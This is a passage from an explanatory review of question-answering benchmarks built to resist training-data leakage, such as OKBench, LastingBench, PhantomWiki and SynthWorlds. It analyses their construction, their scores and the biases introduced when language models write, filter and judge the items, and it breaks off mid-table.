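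The newest model does best although it is less than half the size of the others. Lin and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain this, because the newest model's rating on a leaderboard of user preferences is only 6.7% higher than the oldest model's. That percentage is misleading because the ratings have no natural zero. The gap of 84 points means that users would prefer the newest model to the oldest about 62% of the time, which is a clear improvement. The fast-changing sports facts are better evidence that newer training data is the cause, since accuracy on them rose by about 24 points, compared with 17 for sports questions overall. For films, however, the gain on fast-changing facts was slightly smaller than the overall gain.

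Lin and colleagues build the benchmark from papers on a chosen topic, published in a chosen period after the models' stated cutoffs. Their three collections cover reinforcement learning (training by reward), governance and policy, and bioinformatics. A program called EvoKG extracts entities and relations from the papers, merges different names for the same thing, and records which passage supports each relation. If papers disagree, it keeps the competing relations with confidence scores.

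In a separate test on 106 sets of documents, EvoKG recovered 71% of the facts that people had marked, compared with 66% for the next-best method. These figures measure how many facts EvoKG misses, but not how many false triples it adds.

The program then samples a path through the graph and makes the last entity the answer. A language model receives the path and the supporting passages and writes a question, or declines if the evidence is insufficient. Another check uses a language model to reject items that need outside knowledge or whose answer the evidence doesn't support. Questions that are unclear or mention things like "this paper" or "Theorem 12" are also out. The result is 2,869 questions of six types:

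- 751 ask for one fact.
- 460 ask for one fact under a condition, such as a year.
- 509 require several hops.
- 454 require several hops through entities with many links, which offer more wrong turns.
- 346 are counterfactual. They change a detail, such as the method or dataset, and ask how the outcome would differ.
- 349 are open-ended and ask for a short explanation.

### Does HybridRAG-Bench require the documents?

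Four models scored between 23% and 44% when they answered without any documents. EvoReasoner, the best system with access to the papers, scored 69% to 76% with DeepSeek V3.2, the largest of the four models. EvoReasoner comes from the same earlier work as EvoKG, the program that built the graph, so it may suit this benchmark better than its competitors.

The overall scores hide large differences between question types. The table shows how Qwen2.5 72B did on the governance and policy papers:

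| Question type | No documents, step-by-step reasoning | Text search | EvoReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 27.5% | 51.7% | 69.8% |
| One fact with a condition | 27.3% | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| Several hops | 24.8% | 35.2% | 54.5% |
| Several hops, difficult | 21.0% | 23.5% | 49.0% |
| Counterfactual | 91.9% | 23.4% | 83.1% |
| Open-ended | 40.7% | 72.3% | 82.9% |

Models can answer the counterfactual questions without the papers, because the gold answers are cautious statements about what might change, which a model can produce from general knowledge. Supplying passages even makes the answers worse, perhaps because the model then looks for an explicit answer and finds none. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues supplied only neighbouring facts from the graph, models often replied that they didn't know.

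Leaving these questions out makes the gain from text search larger. With text search, accuracy rises from 39% to 44% across all six types, weighted by the number of questions, but from 25% to 44% on the four types that ask for specific facts. The benchmark therefore tests search better than its overall scores suggest.

The 25% still needs an explanation, since the papers are supposed to be newer than the model. Lin and colleagues assume that the facts are also new, but they don't test this. New papers repeat a lot of old knowledge, such as what a well-known algorithm does or who developed it. The program can turn such a sentence into a question, so a question from a new paper may test an old fact. The model may also have guessed some answers correctly, and the language model that marks the answers may have been too lenient.

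The papers may not be new to every model either. Lin and colleagues list July 2024 as the cutoff for DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in late 2025. Its developers may have trained it on more recent text. The model had the highest direct-answer score in all three fields, though its size could also explain that.

### OKBench: a new test every day

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shortens the gap between event and question to a day. Its program collects the past 24 hours of news from outlets such as the BBC and Reuters instead of using a knowledge graph, and GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each article. A second prompt rejects questions that mention "the article", lack a clear date or refer vaguely to people and events. One run produced 2,350 questions for about $4.21, so anyone can make a new test when they need one. Each set gets a unique signature so researchers can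 tell which set a score refers to.

With the test from 22 March 2025, Li and colleagues compared closed-book answers with an oracle test that supplied the original article. They also had models answer in their own words:

| Model | Multiple choice, no article | Multiple choice, with article | Own words, no article | Own words, with article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 96.6% | 17.7% | 91.8% |
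| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 95.7% | 16.1% | 90.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1% | 59.1% | 4.6% | 70.1% |

GPT-4o's training data end in 2023, so it can't have learned this news from them. It still got 60% of the multiple-choice questions right, far more than the 25% expected from guessing. It lost most of that advantage without the options, which suggests that it had often ruled out wrong ones. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which required answers in a model's own words to match the article's wording almost exactly.

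Some of the questions were also about old facts. One asks in which year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed, which was 1957, but the articles mentioned it when he was in hospital in 2025. Four doctoral students judged a sample of 200 questions and found 92% clear, but only 66% both clear and fresh. They often disagreed about freshness. When two students judged the same 40 questions, they agreed on only two that were not fresh. The 66% is therefore a rough estimate, but it shows that recent articles can contain old facts, as with the papers in HybridRAG-Bench.

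Li and colleagues also found that search made up for most of the missing knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 30.9% without articles and 93.5% with the three articles whose wording best matched the question. OKBench is therefore a good test of whether a system can find recent news. It is not a good test of multi-hop reasoning, because each question comes from a single article.

### LastingBench: rewriting the evidence

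All these benchmarks repeatedly need fresh material. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to repair old benchmarks by changing facts in the documents so that a remembered answer becomes wrong.

Fang and colleagues first check for leakage by having models answer questions without documents. GPT-4o gave exactly the gold answer to 41% of their HotpotQA questions, 35% of those from 2WikiMultihopQA and 27% of those from MuSiQue. The much smaller Qwen2.5 7B did so for 26%, 24% and 9%. Fang and colleagues count every such answer as leakage, although the model may have combined separate facts or guessed.

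They also use two tests in which the model has the documents. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the question so that it contradicts the original, and a model that still gives the original answer counts as relying on memory. Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer on 40% of the HotpotQA questions. But that answer is still in the documents, so a model that reads carelessly could give it without relying on memory.

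The other test rewords the question without changing its meaning. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen3 8B's score fell from 83% to 50%, which looks like memorisation, but the score of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rose from 63% to 80%. Across the nine models, scores fell by only about 3 points on average.

With DeepSeek-R1 as the detector, the three tests together flag 81% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions, 71% of HotpotQA and 61% of MuSiQue as leaked. These rates are probably much too high. According to the text of *LastingBench*, failing on the reworded question counts only if the model got the original right, but the published algorithm leaves out this condition, so it would also count questions that are too hard for DeepSeek-R1 as leaked.

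For each flagged question, the program asks DeepSeek-R1 for an answer and its reasoning, and uses both to find the passages that contain the evidence. It then writes several versions of these passages that contradict the original facts. In one example, it replaces "Dubai" with "Mars".

The method chooses among the versions using perplexity (PPL), a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a question q and a rewritten passage C′, it picks the version with the highest PPL(q) − PPL(q | C′). Fang and colleagues interpret a high value as a strong contradiction of what the model knows. But the value is highest for the passage that makes the question least surprising, so it seems to measure how well the passage and the question fit together.

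Scores usually fell after the rewriting. On HotpotQA, Fang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with a random alternative and changing the evidence to match, without choosing the strongest contradiction. These are some of the exact-match scores:

| Model | Original | Random rewriting | LastingBench rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 50% | 42% |
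| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 42% | 48% |
| Average of all ten models | 60% | 45% | 41% |

Random rewriting accounts for about three-quarters of the average drop, so the more elaborate selection adds little. The drop also doesn't measure how much models had relied on memory because, as in AntiLeakBench, the document now contradicts what they memorized, and a model that rejects a claim that something is on Mars gets no credit. The rewriting may also have broken some items, for example if an unchanged passage still states the old fact. Replacing names throughout a collection, as Gu and colleagues do, avoids this inconsistency.

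The MuSiQue results also suggest that the rewriting changes more than the role of memory. GPT-4o's score fell from 51% to 39%, but Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 23% to 33%. Taking away a model's memory can't improve its score, so the new passages were probably easier to read or to match with the question.

Fang and colleagues hope that the rewritten benchmarks will also resist future leakage. They trained four models on the original and rewritten versions of 2WikiMultihopQA and found that the models made larger prediction errors on the rewritten version throughout training. This shows that the false facts are harder to learn, but a model trained on the published items could still memorise answers such as "Mars".

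## Invented and renamed worlds

Changing a single fact often creates contradictions elsewhere. In *PhantomWiki*, Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) give the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, which would contradict a statement in the article on Beethoven that the two may have met in 1787. To make the facts a model remembers useless without creating such contradictions, a builder can replace the whole world, either by inventing people and facts from scratch or by keeping the structure of a real graph and renaming its entities. Unlike questions about recent events, neither method requires knowing a model's training cutoff.

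### PhantomWiki: a world generated by rules

PhantomWiki is a program rather than a fixed dataset. For each test, it generates a new world of n people:

1. It builds family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or a child, within limits such as a maximum number of children.
2. It makes any two people friends with a fixed probability.
3. It gives everyone a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, and a random job and hobby from lists of more than 300 jobs and 600 hobbies.
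4. It fills in templates to produce a short article about each person, with sentences like "The hobby of David is birdwatching."
5. It generates questions and computes the answers.

Gong and colleagues also tried having Llama 3.3 70B write the articles, but found factual errors and used only templates.

The questions come from a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols until only text is left. This is a simplified part of it:

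```
S   →  Who is R?
R   →  the <relation> of R'
R'  →  R   or   <name>
```

Since R' can turn back into R, a question can be as long as the builder wants. Going through the loop twice gives "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" Whenever the program applies a rule, it also adds the matching condition to a query in Prolog, a programming language for logic. Here the query amounts to:

```
?- friend("David", X), nephew(X, Y).
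```

The Prolog program contains all the facts of the world, plus rules such as "Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A and Y is a son of A". Suppose David's only friend is Anna, her only sibling is Tom, and Tom's only son is Leo. Then X must be Anna and Y must be Leo. The articles mention only friends and immediate family, so a reader needs three steps to get from David to Leo.

Generating the world with a program avoids several faults found in other benchmarks. No language model writes the questions, so their wording can't drift from the query. Prolog returns every answer, and no fact can be missing because the program created them all. This makes counting questions like "How many brothers does David have?" safe, although they are risky on Wikidata. The main remaining danger is a mistake in the program, which would affect every world it generates.

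### How many worlds are possible

Gong and colleagues estimate that the number of possible worlds grows like 2^(n²) × cⁿ. The first factor counts friendship networks, since each pair of people can be friends or not. The second counts combinations of personal facts, with c choices for each of the n people.

The n² is somewhat too high because it counts each pair twice, but the corrected number of worlds is still enormous. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, which allows 2^1225, or about 10^369, friendship networks. With 300 jobs and 600 hobbies, each person has 180,000 possible combinations, so all fifty together have about 10^263. Multiplying the two gives more than 10^600 worlds, before counting names or family trees.

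A model has therefore almost certainly not seen the same world in training. But these worlds share the same kinds of relations and sentence patterns, so the estimate doesn't rule out that seeing one world helps with another. Gong and colleagues say they have not yet tested how well PhantomWiki resists memorisation.

### Scores by number of steps and size of world

Gong and colleagues generated 500 questions per world and tested models in three main ways. The model received all the articles at once, received only the four that best matched the question, or searched repeatedly while reasoning. The F1 score here compares the model's list of answers with the correct list, so naming two of David's four friends and nobody else gives precision p = 1 and recall r = 1/2.

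| Model and method | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all articles | 50.7% | 41.0% | too long |
| GPT-4o, one search | 20.5% | 13.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o, repeated search | 38.7% | 37.4% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all articles | 48.4% | 26.0% | too long |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one search | 17.6% | 10.9% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, repeated search | 35.8% | 35.6% | 30.9% |

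In the worlds of 50 people, models given all the articles or allowed repeated searches answered the easiest questions almost perfectly. Their scores fell as the number of steps grew, and with all the articles they approached zero at about 15 steps. With a single search, scores were near zero at five steps. A single search fails early because a question may not name everyone whose article is needed. For example, the question about David's friend doesn't mention Anna.

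These models are from 2024, and current ones would surely score higher. GPT-4o with repeated search lost less than 2 points when the world became 100 times larger. One likely reason is that everyone in these worlds has a unique name, so a model that has found a person's full name can go straight to that person's article. In a real collection, several people might share that name.

PhantomWiki is unusually regular in other ways too. Jobs and hobbies are independent of each other and of family, and friendships form at random, whereas real friends tend to have friends in common. A search method that works well on PhantomWiki may do worse on a collection with ambiguous names and pages that link to thousands of others.

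### SynthWorlds: a real graph with new names

Gu and colleagues wanted to keep the complexity of a real graph, so they built SynthWorlds from a January 2025 copy of Wikidata. Their program starts from entities with popular Wikipedia pages and follows links for 11 rounds. A few relations, such as "instance of", account for a large share of Wikidata's facts and would dominate a simple random sample, so the program weights a relation with N candidate facts by N^0.4. A relation with 100 candidates is only about six times as likely to be chosen as a relation with one. The program then keeps only a densely connected core in which every entity has at least 19 links.

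Next, a language model renames the people, places, organisations and other named entities. Ryan Reynolds, for example, becomes Derek Veylan. The model receives the type of each entity, so a river still gets a name that suits a river. If an entity's old name contained the name of a related entity, the model also receives that related entity's new name. Vancouver becomes Metronis, so George Vancouver becomes Altheon Metronis. All dates shift forward by 39 years, which keeps parents older than their children. The program leaves out figures such as heights, because a mountain of 8,848 metres is recognisable under any name.

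GPT-5-mini then writes the documents for the renamed world first. In a document about Austria, it might add facts about Vienna from its training, but it has no such facts about an invented country. It marks every mention of an entity with an identifier, then uses the identifiers to put the real names back in a second version. This produces two collections with almost the same sentences. The paper gives the number of documents in each as 6,920 in one place and 6,290 in another, presumably because of a typing error.

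As a last check, GPT-5-mini is told that each renamed document describes a real entity in disguise and tries to identify it. The program removes every document whose entity the model identifies correctly. Building the whole benchmark cost $372 in model fees, about half of which went to this check.

Two researchers checked 798 facts against the documents and found that 98.8% were present and none were contradicted. Model-written prose can therefore be very faithful when the model is good and a program checks its output, so the errors that deterred Gong and colleagues may be less of a problem with newer models. There is less evidence about the questions. Another researcher inspected 30 and approved them all, but with a sample that small, almost 10% of all the questions could still be faulty.

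Renaming also makes factual errors in Wikidata harmless. A renamed actor doesn't exist, so a gold answer about his birthplace is wrong only if it disagrees with the documents.

### The knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as P_R − P_S, where P_R is a model's score in the real-name world and P_S its score in the renamed one. Since the questions have the same structure in both, the difference should show how much familiarity with the real entities helps. These are the F1 scores on the 1,200 questions:

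| Model and setting | Real names | New names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, search during reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, evidence supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, closed-book | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one search | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, search during reasoning | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
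| Gemini 2.0 Flash, evidence supplied | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

The closed-book scores in the renamed world are close to zero, which confirms that the renaming works. The closed-book gap of about 20 points is therefore essentially the ordinary closed-book score. The other rows provide information that a closed-book test can't.

A single search raises both scores but widens the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini. The Gemini change is well within sampling error and the GPT-5-mini change is borderline, so it is safer to conclude only that one search doesn't close the gap. Searching repeatedly during reasoning narrows the gap by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini.

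Much of the remaining gap comes from the search. With one search, about 56% of the needed documents were among the top five results in the real-name world, but only 45% in the renamed one. The search system uses a language model to index the documents, and Gu and colleagues suspect that such systems work less well on unfamiliar material. A benchmark with famous entities may therefore overstate how well a search system would work on a company's internal files.

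When the documents are supplied, the gap disappears for GPT-5-mini and reverses for Gemini. Subtracting a closed-book score from a score with documents can therefore mislead as an estimate of how well a model reads. GPT-5-mini can get about 22 points from memory, but memory adds nothing to its 88 points with documents, presumably because the model could have answered most of the questions it knows from memory by reading the documents.

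Gu and colleagues attribute the reversal to remembered facts distracting the models from the text. Mistakes in restoring the real names may also contribute, because they affect only the real-name version. One published real-name question asks when someone began residing in "Arathon", apparently an invented name that the program failed to change back. In another example, a writer's renamed biography lists two different award nominations where the real-name version lists the same one twice. If such mistakes are common, the measured gaps are slightly too small.

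In a second test, the model must follow links from one page, such as Geoffrey Hinton's, to another, such as Ryan Reynolds's. Memory helps here in a different way, because with real names a model can plan ahead. For example, it can reason that Ghent is in Belgium, so its page probably links to pages about Brussels. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links, it succeeded in 50.8% of cases with real names and 19.8% with new ones. Adding the text of the pages raised these figures to 52.3% and 30.6%. The text helped far more with new names, but a gap of about 22 points remained.

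### Clues that survive renaming

New names leave a model's general knowledge intact, as Gu and colleagues intend, including that hospitals employ doctors and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. This knowledge isn't enough to answer the questions without the documents, but it can help a model choose between candidate answers in them. A model can also still use shortcuts, such as picking the only person in the documents who has a city named after them.

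Consistent renaming also preserves clues in the names. The renamed version of the running example is "Who is the namesake of the city where Derek Veylan was born?" A model that learns that Veylan was born in Metronis and sees the name Altheon Metronis anywhere in the documents can guess the answer without reading how the city got its name. Even "Metronis" alone gets partial credit, as "Vancouver" does in the original. Unrelated names would remove this clue, but a city named after someone with a completely different name would make little sense. A builder could instead leave out questions whose answer shares a word with a bridge entity.

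Clues of this kind exist in both worlds, so they inflate both scores and mostly cancel out in the gap between them. Clues that exist only in the real-name world distort the gap more. The renaming program treats two names as related only if one contains the other and the graph links them. "Canadian Football League" doesn't contain "Canada", so the league and the country would get unrelated names. In the real-name world, a model could connect them by their spelling, which would widen the gap and be mistaken for remembered knowledge.

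Some entities may also still be recognisable. The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn on 15 January 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood on 15 January 1974. The renamed page still has his birthday, his genre and the spacing of his awards. GPT-5-mini didn't recognise him, but a stronger model might, especially if it had learned from the published paper that all dates are shifted by 39 years. Chemical elements are also a problem because the program doesn't rename words that start with a lowercase letter, so einsteinium could keep its name on a page where Einstein has an invented one. Gu and colleagues removed the renamed pages where this could happen.

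### What models learn from invented documents

An invented world is no longer new to a model that has been trained on it. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of such training. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write a structured sheet of details, such as people and places, for each. GPT-4o then used each sheet to write news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, social media feeds and corporate documents. It also wrote questions, and the researchers used only those it couldn't answer without the documents.

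They distinguish three kinds of memorisation. It is verbatim if the model reproduces the exact text, factual if the model can use the information in other words, and stylistic if it picks up the wording or format without the facts. To study these, they continued training several open models on a mix of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text that left out the questions.

With enough repetition, the models memorised documents verbatim, but that didn't mean they could use the facts. Training on the structured sheets improved answers the least, although the model had learned most of those sheets almost perfectly. Training on the varied documents worked better. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because there were far fewer sheets, so the model trained on each one more often. Still, it suggests that later models may learn more easily from a benchmark with varied, realistic prose than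 from one that publishes only lists of facts.

The most important result for benchmark builders comes from a test in which the researchers held back all the documents about a third of the events. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B picked the right answer from four options:

| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
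| Events the model never saw | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved by about 13 points on both. It can't have learned facts about events it wasn't trained on, so most of the improvement must come from patterns that the events share.

One such pattern was a flaw in the answer options. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, and the model often chose it before training. Between a quarter and a third of the questions that the model got right only after training were ones where it had stopped choosing this option. The researchers looked for other explanations, such as names or words shared between the two sets of events, but none accounted for the rest. The documents may also have been more alike than intended. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found it hard to make GPT-4o produce varied fiction, and many of its questions were duplicates.

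Replacing a leaked world with a new one from the same pipeline therefore removes the leaked facts, but a model that has learned the pipeline's patterns still has an advantage.

### Training on the generator

If a generator is public, developers can produce as much practice material as they want, even if no world has leaked. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*. They used several generators, including PhantomWiki, which some of them had worked on, and GSM-Infinite, which produces school maths problems from random graphs of calculations.

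They compared two kinds of training on GSM-Infinite. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They then tested the models on new problems from the same generator and on HotpotQA, whose questions come from people:

| Model and training | New GSM-Infinite problems | HotpotQA (F1) |
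|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, no extra training | 2% | 36% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, imitation | 77% | 40% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, reinforcement learning | 65% | 48% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, no extra training | 14% | 59% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, imitation | 77% | 58% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, reinforcement learning | 85% | 67% |

Imitation raised the smaller model's score on the generator's own test by 75 points, but its HotpotQA score by only about 4, which is barely more than sampling error. It also put the smaller model 63 points ahead of the larger model, which had no extra training but scores 19 points higher on HotpotQA. Every test problem was new, so neither model could have memorised the answers. A new test from a public generator can still rank models wrongly if only some of them have trained on that generator's problems.

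Reinforcement learning was more useful because it improved both scores. Training the same way on PhantomWiki's invented families raised Qwen3 0.6B's scores by 56% to 131% in relative terms on five benchmarks based on real documents or rewritten versions of them. The models also did better on PhantomWiki questions with more steps than any in their training data. A high PhantomWiki score after such training therefore partly reflects a general skill, but it probably overstates that skill compared with a score from a model without that training.

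In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) extended this to search. They trained four small models on about 55,000 questions about one world of 1,000 people, and the models had to find the articles themselves. The trained models did as well on a new world of the same size and slightly worse on one ten times larger. Testing models on a new or larger world therefore does little to offset the advantage they gain from this kind of training.

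The training also changed the knowledge advantage gap on SynthWorlds. These figures are the differences between the published average F1 scores:

| Model | Gap before training | Gap after training on PhantomWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.0 | 8.4 |

For Qwen2.5 3B, the gap between real and new names almost vanished, while training on real questions about Wikipedia widened it to about 11 points. Kabra and colleagues conclude that invented worlds force a model to learn to search because it can't fall back on memory. The results for the two Qwen models support this, but the changes for the other two are small enough to be chance. Forgetting doesn't explain the narrower gap, since Qwen2.5 3B improved from 17.7 to 34.6 with real names and from 9.9 to 34.2 with new ones. Some of the larger gain with new names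 may come from practice with invented names.

Training a model on generated questions can also reveal shortcuts in them. The researchers added conditions to the questions to make training more useful, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" But the models learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because a rare hobby was often enough to bring up the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real benchmarks. The researchers had also left out questions that start with "How many", since a model can earn too much reward on these without solving them. A builder could test a generator by training a small model on its questions and checking whether the model gets high scores without following the intended steps.

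One possible defence is to keep part of the generator secret, such as some of its relations and sentence patterns, and use that part only for testing. If a model does much better on the public part than on the secret part, and models never trained on the generator's output do not, the first model has probably adapted to the generator. But outsiders can't check the secret part for errors or generate their own tests from it.

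## How the models used to build a benchmark shape its scores

The language models that help build a benchmark often take the test as well. GPT-4o, for example, wrote MDBench's documents, checked its questions and then answered them. A model can have four roles in building and scoring a benchmark, and each can bias the results:

- A writer words the questions or documents and sometimes supplies the gold answers. It may favour topics it knows well and phrasing it finds easy, and it may repeat its own mistakes when it takes the test.
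- A checker looks for faults in the items. If it resembles the writer, it may misread a badly worded question in the way the writer meant it, and let it pass.
- A filter answers the items, and the builder keeps or drops each one depending on the result.
- A judge decides whether an answer in free wording is right, and may prefer answers that resemble its own.

### Keeping only what a model can solve

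Suppose a builder has 1,000 items, 100 of them with a wrong gold answer, and keeps only those where model M gives the gold answer when shown the evidence. M does so on 90% of the 900 correctly labeled items, which is 810, and happens to match the wrong gold answer on 5 of the other 100. The builder keeps 815 items, and the share with a wrong gold answer falls from 10% to 0.6%.

Keeping only the items M answers correctly removes 90 sound items, all of them too hard for M. M then scores 100% if it takes the test under the same conditions and answers consistently. Suppose a better model, N, solves 95% of the sound items, regardless of which ones M solves, and none of the bad ones. N would beat M by 85.5% to 81.5% on the full set, but would score about 94% to M's 100% on the filtered set. Real models tend to fail on the same hard items, so N would probably score higher than 94%, but no model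 could beat M.

The size of this effect depends on how much the filter removes. Cattaneo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter the GTSQA test questions in this way, and it removed only 8 of 1,630. The filter therefore raised GPT-4o-mini's oracle score by at most about half a point. The effect could be much larger in MDBench, where GPT-4o's filtering and some simpler checks removed about two-thirds of the items.

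A builder can reduce the bias by keeping an item if any of several models from different companies solves it, or by having people review the failures.

### Dropping what models know already

Removing the questions that models can answer closed-book has the opposite effect on the filter models. Suppose models A and B are equally good and can each answer 200 of 1,000 questions from memory, with 100 questions in common. With documents, each also answers half of its other 800 questions correctly, so both score 60%. If the builder removes the 200 questions that A can answer from memory, A gets 400 of the remaining 800 right, or 50%. B can still answer 100 of them from memory and gets half of the other 700 right, so it scores 56%.

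Moharir and colleagues used their closed-book test of RECON as a filter of this kind, removing the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered correctly. Requiring two correct answers makes the filter less dependent on any one model and reduces the number of questions removed because of lucky guesses, though not to zero. If three models guess independently on a six-option question with one right answer, at least two will be right about 7% of the time. RECON has 392 such questions, so lucky guesses could account for up to about 30 of the 190 removals.

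All three filter models were also evaluated on the main test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no part in the filter, had the highest accuracy on the case files at 22.4%, about 30 questions ahead of GPT-5.1 at 20.3%. GPT-5.1 would have matched it on the full set if it had answered 30 more of the 190 removed questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is possible but not very likely. The difference between their main scores, which include partial credit and penalties, is within sampling error, and Moharir and colleagues draw no conclusions from the ranking of systems with similar scores.

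The filter matters more for the closed-book scores on the remaining 1,414 questions. GPT-5.1 gets only 4.1% of them right, but Moharir and colleagues point out that the filtering itself makes this figure too low. The three models gave at least 380 correct answers to the removed questions alone, so their average closed-book accuracy on the full set must have been at least 8%.

### Building new items from a model's failures

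Some builders go further and use a model's failures as raw material. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSEVAL*, gave GPT-5.2 questions from existing datasets, including HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions, and collected 449 that it got wrong. For each failure, a model records the step that went wrong and what triggered it, such as a table that mixes monthly and yearly prices. The pipeline then generates new items in one of two ways:

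- If GPT-5.2 lacked a fact, the pipeline turns the original question and its gold answer into a statement. It combines this with another fact from the source to make a new question that still depends on the missing fact.
- If GPT-5.2 had the facts but reasoned badly, the pipeline invents a new source with fictional entities and writes a question with the same trap.

Two model reviewers then check each item. The result is 1,929 items, and GPT-5.2 did most of the work of making them. These are some of the scores:

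| Model | Graph questions, missing fact | Graph questions, reasoning | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.6% | 54.2% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 49.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33.9% | 53.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.8% | 51.3% | 31.7% |

On the graph questions with a missing fact, GPT-5.2 does far worse than two much older open models. These questions ask about facts that GPT-5.2 had already got wrong, but they weren't selected against the other models, so the gap doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 knows less. If two equally good models each fail on a random 10% of questions, the first would score 0% on a test made of its own failures, and the second would score 90%.

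Bad seed questions may be an even bigger problem. The missing facts for the graph questions come from GPT-5.2's 114 failures on 400 questions from ComplexWebQuestions. Zhang and colleagues found only about half of the items in that dataset correct. At that rate, about 200 of the 400 questions would be faulty, so in most of the 114 failures, GPT-5.2 could have been right and the gold answer wrong or outdated. The pipeline would then treat the wrong answer as a fact and build new questions on it. Older models might do better on these questions because they learned the same outdated facts.

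Scores on this kind of graph question can depend heavily on these statements. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 15.7% to 83.6% when they left out the step that isolates the missing fact. Their human reviewers would probably not have noticed a false statement, because for these items they checked whether the question needed a fact missing from the source, not whether the recorded fact was true.

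A score on such a set therefore shows how far a model shares the weaknesses of GPT-5.2, rather than how well it answers questions in general. On the graph questions, it may also show how often the model agrees with faulty gold answers. The set is most useful for finding what GPT-5.2 gets wrong, if someone first checks the seed questions. The items with invented sources are more trustworthy because their answers don't depend on the old datasets.

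### Whether models do better on their own material

GPT-5.2's low score comes from selection and is weak evidence of whether writing a test helps a model pass it. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models. Each wrote a maths benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark, and all seven took every test. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy on a test by the average of all seven to get a relative score. They defined self-bias as a model's relative score on its own benchmark minus its relative score on a human-written one.

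The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in general knowledge. A model that is average on human-written maths questions would therefore score about 10% above average on maths questions it wrote itself, for example 66% where the average is 60%.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to separate the causes. To measure the effect of style, they had each model reword human-written questions. To measure the effect of topic, they used each model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer them in place of people. To measure the effect of wrong answers, they had each model supply the gold answers to human-written questions, so any mistake it repeated in the test would count as correct.

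| Source of self-bias | Maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Measured together | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but wrong answers clearly contribute the most. This favors benchmarks that compute their answers from a graph, because the writing model's factual mistakes can't become gold answers. The model's topics and wording can still favor it, but those effects were small here.

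*Silencer* also introduces a method of the same name for reducing the bias. The models share their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and reconsider their gold answers after seeing the other models' answers. The method then combines the benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined results. This brought self-bias close to zero and raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. It can't remove a bias that all the models share, though, because a benchmark without that bias would disagree with the combined results and get less weight.

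A model that writes a benchmark can also favour itself when it judges the answers. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) was an early study of whether automatic judges prefer text from similar models. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied writing and judging together. Three models each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English. Each model then ranked the translations of the texts it had written, and on average it ranked its own first.

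The table shows how many places higher a model ranked on its own benchmark than on those of the other two. In the first column, a separate program scored the translations, so only the writing could cause a bias:

| Model | Wrote the texts | Wrote the texts and judged the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
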